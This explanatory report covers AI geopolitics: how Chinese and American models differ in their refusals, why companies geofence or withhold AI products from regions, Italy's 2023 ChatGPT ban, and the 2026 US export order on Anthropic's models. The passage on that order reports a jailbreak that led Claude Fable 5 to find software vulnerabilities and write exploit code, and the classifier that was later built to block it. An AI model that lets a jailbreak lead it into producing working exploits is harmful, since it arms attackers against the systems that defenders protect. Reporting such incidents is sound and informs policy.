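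A model's refusals and opinions can also suggest different biases. The models tested by the Oversight Board refused requests for flyers about restrictive governments more often than requests about freer ones, but they were not significantly more likely to refuse to give an opinion of restrictive governments. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They were also more likely to advise people not to protest against the restrictive ones, but they often cited the danger to the protester rather than any merit in those governments.

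The results also depend on which models were tested. ChatGLM refused 10% of Pan and Xu's questions and Baichuan 60%, so a study that included only ChatGLM would reach a different conclusion about "Chinese AI" than one that included only Baichuan. Bladon and Bent used models small enough to run on one graphics card, and Martorell and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning that many current models use. Several of the models in these studies date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

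None of the comparisons between countries can show that a law caused a model's behaviour, because Chinese and American developers differ in their training data, staff, customers and budgets as well as their regulators. Pan and Xu noticed that ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one in their sample from before the 2023 measures took effect. Regulation could explain this, but ChatGLM was also developed at a university, which may have made its developers less restrictive.

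The experiments that change one thing at a time give stronger evidence of cause, but they address narrower questions. Liu and colleagues showed that the name "China" triggers refusals, but not who or what caused the models to react to it. Waight and colleagues showed that state media can change a small Llama model's behavior, but they could not run the same experiment on GPT or Claude. Bladon and Bent could not tell which part of post-training changed Qwen's behavior, or whether Alibaba intended the result. Better evidence would come from a developer releasing copies of a model from each stage of training, or from comparing the versions that one Chinese company serves at home and abroad.

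### How alike the models are

On most subjects, models from rival countries give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, each with many possible good answers. When they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Across their sample of open-ended requests, the average similarity in meaning between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o were among the more similar pairs.

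The similarity extends to values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang et al., 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries, using two questionnaires about morals and social attitudes. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese changed this only slightly. Shared web text and the distillation of American models could both explain the result. A government that pays for a national model to preserve local values may get one that handles the local language and customs well but still reflects much the same values as other countries' models. Similar models may also make the same mistakes, which matters for safety.

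The clearest national difference concerns a small set of subjects, and how far it divides people depends on where they live. A student in Nairobi can ask both DeepSeek and ChatGPT about Liu Xiaobo and compare the answers. A student in Chengdu cannot easily do so, because China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Differences between models become fragmentation rather than variety when people cannot compare them. Even people who can choose between models may not know they need to, because developers seldom disclose which model an application uses. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because an inscription praising Mao Zedong stands nearby. A tourist who got the same refusal from a travel app built on that model would have had no reason to suspect a political cause.

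## Why do companies withhold AI products from some regions?

AI developers often choose to delay a product in a region, remove some of its features or never sell it there. This is called regional withholding. OpenAI, for example, does not offer ChatGPT in China, which also blocks it. Withholding differs from a government order, such as Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT or the American order that shut foreigners out of Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Companies carry out both kinds of restriction through geofencing, which limits access by the user's location, nationality or place of business.

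### How geofencing works and how it leaks

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai wants to use a chatbot whose American developer does not serve China. When she opens the website, the developer's server looks up her IP address, the number that identifies her connection, in a database that matches addresses to countries. She can get around this check with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes her traffic through a machine in another country, such as Japan. The developer can block addresses that belong to VPN companies, but new addresses keep appearing, and the block also shuts out Japanese customers who use a VPN for privacy.

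Next she needs an account. The developer may text a code to a phone number in a supported country, and a paid plan requires a bank card, which shows the country where it was issued. She can rent a foreign number and borrow a card, or buy a ready-made account. An identity check is harder to get around, but someone abroad can pass it and give her the password.

A phone maker has more information for deciding which users to block. When Apple first withheld its AI features from the EU, it disabled them only on iPhones that were in the EU and whose owners had registered their Apple accounts there, so an American tourist in Rome could still use them.

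Location checks do not stop a Chinese company from signing up through its office in Singapore, so since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another place it does not serve. Enforcing this rule requires tracing ownership through countries that may not publish shareholders' names. An owner can hide its stake by having a foreign nominee hold it, and a restricted company can get access through a reseller that does not check its customers.

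People can run open-weight models on their own computers, so developers cannot block a region at the server and rely on the licence instead. Meta's licences for some Llama models give no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, although they may use finished products that others have built on those models. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator, excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea, and forbids using the model's output there. Nothing in the files enforces these terms, so a hobbyist in the EU can download a copy and ignore them, but a bank's lawyers will not let it do the same.

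Many people use AI products despite regional restrictions. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) examined scientific preprints in computing, engineering and biomedicine for signs of ChatGPT and found that its use was generally higher in countries where it was prohibited. It attributes this to a quick trade in approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and proxy servers. Scientists who write in a second language have more to gain from a chatbot, which could explain part of the difference, but the study found no evidence that the restrictions had reduced their use.

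### What a developer weighs

A developer deciding whether to enter a region compares what it would earn there with the cost of complying, the fines it expects and the cost of waiting. Let *R* be its yearly profit in the region before those costs, *T* the number of years the product will sell, *C* the cost of compliance, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of getting it. Launching at once is worth

*RT* − *C*₀ − *p*₀*F*

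and launching after a delay of *d* years is worth

*R*(*T* − *d*) − *L* − *C*₁ − *p*₁*F*

where *L* is the profit lost because some customers have settled on a rival. Staying out for good is worth nothing. The numbers in the table are invented. They describe a product that earns €400 million a year for four years and a possible fine of €6 billion. The chance of the fine is 20% if the company launches now and 2% if it first spends a year working things out with the regulator.

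| € million, invented | Launch now | Wait a year | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit in the region | 1,600 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Customers lost to rivals | 0 | −150 | 0 |
| Compliance | −300 | −250 | 0 |
| Expected fine | −1,200 | −120 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 680 | 0 |

Waiting is better than launching at once when the cost of the delay, *Rd* + *L*, is less than what it saves, (*C*₀ − *C*₁) + (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*F*. Here the delay costs €550 million and saves €1,130 million. Waiting is also better than staying out if the delay is shorter than about 2.7 years and the other costs don't grow in the meantime. The company would launch at once if it put the chance of an immediate fine below about 10%.

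A smaller company might instead stay out of the market. If it had a tenth of the sales and faced a tenth of the fine, but had the same compliance costs, it would lose money whether it launched now or later. Fritz and Giardini, who run the Digital Policy Alert database of technology rules, likewise argue that differing national rules hurt small firms most.

Fines can be large because some laws tie them to a company's global turnover. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the biggest online platforms, allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover, and 20% for repeated infringements. Actual fines have been much smaller. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million over its app store rules, less than 0.2% of Apple's yearly turnover. If the fine in the example were that size, launching at once would be worth €1,200 million, compared with €790 million for waiting.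 Fear of fines alone is therefore a weak explanation for some delays. A company may lose more from the changes a law requires, especially if it has to share a valuable advantage with rivals.

Waiting could also win concessions. If the chance of the €6 billion fine in the earlier example were only 5% after an immediate launch, launching now would be worth €1 billion, more than waiting. But if withholding the product had a 10% chance of winning an exemption worth €4 billion to the company's whole business, waiting would be worth €400 million more and would become the better choice. An outsider could not tell from the delay alone whether the company feared the law or hoped to change it.

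### Cases from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Product | Who lost access | Reason given | Law or policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google's Bard chatbot | EU | Irish regulator wanted more information on privacy | Privacy law | Launched in July 2023 |
| June 2024 | Meta AI assistant | EU | Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on users' posts | Privacy law | Text-only version launched in March 2025 |
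| July 2024 | OpenAI's service for software developers | China | China is not a supported region | Company policy | Still closed |
| September 2024 | Llama 3.2 models that handle images | People and companies based in the EU | Unpredictable European regulation | Mainly privacy law | Llama 4's licence repeated the exclusion in April 2025 |
| October 2024 | Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | EU | Sharing features with rivals could harm privacy and security | Competition law | Launched in April 2025 |
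| December 2024 | Tencent's HunyuanVideo | EU, UK, South Korea | None in the licence | Unclear | Tencent repeated the exclusion in 2025 licences |
| September 2025 | Anthropic's Claude | Companies majority-owned from China and other unsupported places | Legal and security risks | Company security policy | In force |
| June 2026 | Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | EU | Rivals would get unsafe access to users' devices | Competition law | No date by the end of September 2026 |

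Privacy and competition law account for most of the European cases, although people often blame such delays on the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after most of these decisions, though companies may have acted in anticipation of them. That could partly explain why Tencent's licence excludes the EU, but the licence also excludes the UK, which has no general AI law.

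Apple's choice of devices for Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, shows that it was responding to the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Europeans can use the assistant on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads. The AI Act and the EU's privacy law apply to Macs and iPhones alike, but the DMA's duties apply only to products the Commission has designated, which include the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad but not that of the Mac.

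AI law matters more in China. According to Fritz and Giardini, Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese app store because of the country's new rules. Chen (2026) reports in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that Siri AI is also absent there. The DMA cannot be the reason, because it is an EU law.

Anthropic adopted its ownership rule as its own security policy, without a law requiring it. The company argued that Beijing can compel Chinese-controlled firms to share data with its intelligence services, and that these firms could use distillation to build competing models from Claude. Distillation is a commercial concern as well as a security one, because it helps a developer's competitors.

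Fritz and Giardini think diverging AI rules push companies out of markets. They coded 70 requirements in 11 national AI rulebooks, all meant to serve the same international principles, and found that governments give the principles different weight and enforce them differently. For example, more than 40% of the EU's requirements concern accountability, while China devotes more than 30% to fairness. The divergence is well documented, but their examples of its effects are less convincing. OpenAI chose to leave China, Meta's delay in Europe concerned privacy, and Fritz and Giardini themselves attribute Apple's European delay to antitrust rules. Of the cases they list, only the removals from Apple's Chinese store clearly follow from a rule about AI.

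### Apple, Brussels and Siri AI

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a designated platform to give other companies access to the same operating system features that its own services use. Bruegel (2026) notes that the Commission is now applying this article to AI services for the first time, on Google's Android. An assistant such as Siri AI can read messages, open files and carry out tasks inside other apps. If Apple gives its own assistant this access on European iPhones, it must offer rival assistants equivalent access, provided the user consents.

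Apple objects that this would let any assistant act on a phone without the user's continuous oversight. It points out that researchers have hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants would reach the same features safely. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI immediately and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but says the Commission refused.

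The Commission describes the same 18 months as a request for an exemption. In its *EU Citizens Q&A*, it maintains that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new products, that Apple alone decided to withhold this one, and that Apple made no concrete proposal that would have complied with the law. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that during an exemption no other assistant would have an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. According to MLex, Commission official Rita Wezenbeek said Apple wanted a "regulatory holiday." She also dismissed the security objection, saying the DMA already allows companies to take the steps needed to protect users.

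Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, reports that some critics think Apple is deliberately withholding the assistant to put pressure on the EU, and finds the unusually sharp tone of Apple's announcement more remarkable than the delay. Apple's security concern is still real, since an assistant that can make purchases and send messages is dangerous if misused. But an 18-month head start would also be very valuable while people are still choosing which assistant to use, and Apple could have both motives. The letters between Apple and the Commission might show whose account of the talks is accurate, but the Commission refused to release them in response to *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*, a request filed on a public-records website.

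### What programmers lost when Italy banned ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority halted ChatGPT in the country because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train the system. OpenAI restored the service in late April, after responding to the authority's concerns. The sudden loss of access let economists measure how much people relied on the chatbot.

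*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to estimate the effect of the ban. It measures how much the output of about 1,800 Italian users changed from the Monday and Tuesday before the ban to the Monday and Tuesday after it, then subtracts the change among 6,400 users in Austria and France over the same days. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. The result is the effect of the ban if Italian users' output would otherwise have changed by the same amount as that of the Austrian and French users.

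Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%. Kreitmeir and Raschky described this as a fall in output of around 50%. They found no significant difference over the next three working days. Meanwhile, Italians were looking for ways around the ban. Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day, and the number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers had lost a couple of days to finding workarounds.

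The 50% figure is fragile. It concerns releases only, and broader counts of the same users' activity showed no significant change. Their main table compares four measures in two groups of users over two periods, and only one of the 16 results passes the usual 5% threshold, about what chance alone would produce. (They did prefer releases as their measure, which counts somewhat in the result's favour.)

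*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced a smaller paper by the same pair, compared the four working days before Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban with the four after it, for more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Italian users' overall output did not change significantly, although they became about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported bug. Italians with newer accounts became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. ChatGPT may have hindered beginners because it made many programming errors in 2023, or it may have distracted them.

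A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes to code, and inexperienced programmers lost the most. Use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Once the service returned, reviews and discussion of other people's code rose by 9.6%.

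Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. This is a good reason to trust their average more, but it does not fully explain why beginners gained in one study and lost in the other. Both studies probably understate how much ChatGPT helped those who relied on it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that not every developer in such data had used ChatGPT, and that some kept using it through VPNs. GitHub's coding assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, also kept working throughout. Programmers depend on AI much more now, so a similar ban would probably do more harm.

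Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their computers, so the people who evaded the ban were probably using their own devices. A geofence can therefore keep a product out of offices, hospitals and ministries even if individuals evade it easily.

### Has withholding changed any law?

In most cases that have ended, the company gave way or reached an understanding with the regulator, and the law stayed the same. OpenAI gave Italians more information about how it used their data and a way to object. Google launched Bard in Europe after making changes for the Irish regulator. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025 under the existing privacy law. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*), without any change to the DMA.

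Regulators have also won against companies with less at stake in their markets. Italy blocked the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend downloads the next month, and the app returned in April with a revised privacy policy.

Pressure over Siri AI has not yet changed the Commission's position. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, on 30 June 2026. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the call as constructive, but the assistant remained blocked. Apple released the new iPhone software on 14 September without announcing a European date for the assistant. The Commission calls any change to its digital laws, or any pause in enforcing them, a red line.

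In July the Commission ordered Google to open Android to rival AI assistants by 2027, despite Apple's objections to the draft. Apple had objected partly because the order would let rivals use a platform's features for purposes the platform itself does not. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate* finds that the final version leans towards prescribing results rather than technical interfaces, which makes it harder to check whether Google complies. This gives Google more freedom in how to comply, but that freedom is hard to attribute to Apple's withholding of products, because the Commission had consulted Google and many others on the draft.

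Withholding is more likely to have influenced the Digital Omnibus. If it passes, it will give developers firmer legal grounds for training on Europeans' personal data, which was the issue behind Meta's delays. But companies had also lobbied for years, and European politicians were worried about falling behind in AI, so nobody can say how much the missing products contributed. A decision to let Apple launch Siri AI first and open its system to rivals later would be much clearer evidence that withholding works.

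## What happened when a government ordered a model withdrawn from foreigners?

Apple chose to keep Siri AI off European iPhones, but Anthropic had no choice in June 2026, when the US government barred it from letting foreigners use its two best models. For almost three weeks, nobody, including Americans, could use the public model.

### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released the two models, which were versions of the same system, on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had much heavier safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests.

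Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Senior officials heard about this and asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, Anthropic refused (cited in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

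At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own staff, use either model inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

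The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got the model back. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

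By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

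### How export law reached a chatbot

The letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter. BIS, the Commerce office responsible for the chip controls, can use such a letter to tell a single company in confidence that a certain kind of export now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreigner, which made it broader than any seen before.

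Lawyers disagreed about what Anthropic would have been exporting. Suppose a researcher in Manchester puts a question to Fable. Her text travels to a data centre in, say, Virginia, the model works out a reply there, and the reply travels back. She never receives the model. The table sets out three things that Commerce might have meant to control, using the arguments of Rozenshtein and of Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

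| What Commerce might control | Who receives it | Why it might be an export | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Some of Anthropic's staff | The weights are the technology itself | Ordinary users never get them |
| Dangerous answers | Users who manage to obtain them | They may contain information needed to build or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks | This justifies a total ban only if the model's filters don't work |
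| Access to the running model | Every user | Users could copy its abilities through distillation | BIS has treated remote use of software as a service, which it does not control |

Only control of access fits what Commerce ordered, and it has the weakest legal support. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. BIS still had all three on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

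Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. If an American company shows a foreign visitor a program's source code, the version that people write and read, the law may treat this as an export. The law does not treat sharing object code, the version that a computer runs, in the same way, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. By this analogy, distillation is also a laborious way to recover something the developer never handed over, so the mere possibility of it should not make a chat an export. Commerce could reply that distillation works much better than reverse engineering usually does.

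The foreign employees fell under a separate rule on "deemed exports". Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so sharing it with an Indian engineer in San Francisco is treated as an export to India. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt. This part of the order was probably the most legally secure, at least for staff who handle the weights, but Rozenshtein warned that it could exclude some of the people needed to repair the flaw.

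Commerce cited two legal grounds. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second concerns the risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd reason to deny access to a Canadian. Still, Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, and Mayer Brown accepted that the concern about foreign intelligence services had some basis in fact.

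Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that lost access to Fable because it employs developers in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company mainly argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a judge could rule on the order.

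### Was it a justified response to a security flaw?

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and described the order as a last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic had made this easier to believe by arguing that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. Critics quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) thought the government had simply taken the company at its word. An official had good reason to act quickly after hearing from one of Anthropic's own investors that the safeguards had failed.

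The flaw looks less serious in hindsight. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic chose those tests and had a strong interest in getting its product back. But Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved also came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. It was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

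So the danger was probably minor, though it's unclear whether officials could have known that on 12 June. The order's design is harder to defend. It restricted only foreigners, including people who protect hospitals and banks in allied countries, even though an American criminal could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, has a convincing explanation for why the order applied only to foreigners. Officials first wanted Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, but no American law clearly let them recall an AI model from Americans at short notice. Export law was the closest available legal tool, and it distinguishes people by nationality.

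### Was it a "kill switch"?

Many Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington could cut off their access to American technology overnight, as they had long feared. Christakis rejects the charge that the order was aimed at Europe, since Americans lost the models too. This argument holds for the first fortnight but is weaker after 26 June, when American organisations had Mythos 5 again while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners.

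The motive makes little difference to a customer. Christakis agrees that the dependence is real and that one government withdrew a capability from the whole world on undisclosed evidence, reportedly after a ninety-minute ultimatum. Officials may have acted on an honest fear about security and still have shown every foreign buyer how little notice they would get.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

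OpenAI's next model reached foreigners late, although the government had not ordered a delay. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of powerful models before release and ruled out compulsory licences. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

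OpenAI complied and gave the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making such a process a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, defenders and "global partners". OpenAI released the model to everyone else on 9 July, after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

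Officials insist that OpenAI was free to refuse. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both disagree, describing what is in practice a licensing system. OpenAI had just seen Commerce shut down its main rival's best product, so its consent is hard to regard as entirely free.

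The administration reportedly finished its framework for such releases in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

### What foreign governments said, and what they did

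Politicians responded within hours. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national defence. Nolan (2026) collected these and many similar reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. *Dependance Day?*, a note from the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, treats the suspension as a real example of a kill switch. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, was milder, describing Europe as "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asking for cooperation on powerful models, according to China Daily's *EU official says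 Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

Changes in spending or law that resulted from the shutdown are much harder to find. The European Commission presented its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package had a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years, but its laws were still proposals and the Commission had not settled who would pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European requirement. The French developer Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, but talks of that size probably began before the order.

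Participants at a workshop held by Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment on 17 June made much the same point about sovereign AI generally. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many national projects lack clear funding and expertise. It also observes that the international reaction to the Fable order focused mostly on American control, and much less on the dangerous capability that had prompted the order.

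European researchers disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some want massive joint investment in European models, while others think Europe can't catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Ordinary contracts did not protect Anthropic's customers on 12 June, because the order overrode them. A promise of continued access would have to come from the US government, and the Stanford memo doubts that other countries would trust it.

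### Why nationality failed as a border

A developer can use geofencing to determine roughly where a customer is, but not the customer's nationality. It would misclassify a Canadian in Boston as American and an American in Paris as foreign. Many people also use Claude through another company's product, and Anthropic may know nothing about them. Checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of users would have taken months, and the order gave Anthropic no time to do it.

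The partial ban therefore became a total one. At first it caused little fragmentation, because for two weeks nobody had access to Fable, at home or abroad. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which in Anthropic's tests found the same vulnerabilities, remained available everywhere, and Commerce had no power to recall it.

The real division began on 26 June, when the Commerce Department stopped sorting individuals by nationality and started approving organisations. Its exemption for Mythos covered the foreign employees of approved organisations, so nobody had to check their nationalities, and GPT-5.6 was released in a similar way. A list of a hundred organisations is easy to enforce, but it can leave a bank in Frankfurt without a model that its competitor in New York is using.

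Restricting access by nationality could also become workable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of users. With such controls, they could obey the next order exactly as written. The June shutdown also hurt American users and threatened confidence in the American AI industry, which gave the government a reason to end it quickly. A ban that affected only foreigners would put much less pressure on the government to end it.

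## Are countries being sorted into rival AI blocs?

In late June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable was still switched off, the European Commission signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, on behalf of the EU. Following a Chinese proposal, 29 governments founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July. These two groups would be rival blocs in the strong sense if membership decided which chips and models a country could use, and loose clubs if members met and shared some projects but still bought AI from anyone who would sell it.

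The table compares the two founding texts and a separate American statement, which more governments have signed than have signed Pax Silica.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signed | December 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Signatories | 25 by August 2026 | 35 | 37 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Non-binding statement | Agreement founding an international organisation |
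| Permanent bodies | None | None | A council and a secretariat |
| Ban on joining a rival group | None | None | None reported, and any state may join |

### What Pax Silica's members agree to

The first seven signatories of the Pax Silica declaration were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a technology-policy institute in Washington. Later signatories include India, Germany, the UAE, Qatar, the Philippines and several Latin American countries. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a contribution to its "tech sovereignty", which is odd because the EU's main foreign supplier leads the coalition.

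Very little in the declaration is enforceable. In the full text, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces, the signatories "seek", "intend" and "encourage". They intend to cooperate on screening foreign investments, countering unfair trade and protecting sensitive technology. In return, they promise only to "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the full range of AI technology.

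In one sentence about suppliers, the signatories say they seek to build "only trusted" networks, cables and data centres, free from control by "countries or entities of concern". Read literally, that would exclude a data centre run by Huawei. But the text does not name China, define "trusted", set a technical standard or restrict which models a member's citizens may use.

Even that sentence is weaker in the *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website, which drops the word "only" and the reference to countries of concern. This version also leaves out a tribute to President Trump. Neither text lists its signatories, so they alone don't show which governments accepted the stricter wording.

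American officials have made firmer demands outside the declaration. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, said in January that partners, including those in the Gulf, would have to implement "very specific, pretty strict standards", according to MEXC's *US will ‘trust but verify’ in Pax Silica AI coalition* (2026). The next month, the Emirati group G42 announced a framework for meeting Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The Gulf states want many American chips, which gives Washington much more leverage over them than the declaration does.

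The benefits have been slow to arrive. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists a training scheme with Stanford University, a pilot project for ports and customs in Panama, a planned industrial zone in the Philippines and a proposed investment fund, but finds "few tangible outcomes to date". Bean, who wrote the paper, is a fellow at ORF America and supports the initiative, so the criticism probably doesn't come from hostility to it.

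The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is even vaguer. In it, governments support regulation that favours innovation, plan joint research and supply-chain projects, and hope to attract private investment. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". They endorse both open and closed models, as long as they are "trusted", and do not promise to avoid Chinese ones.

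### What WAICO's members agree to

WAICO is legally more substantial. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai and created to promote cooperation on AI and its governance. Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

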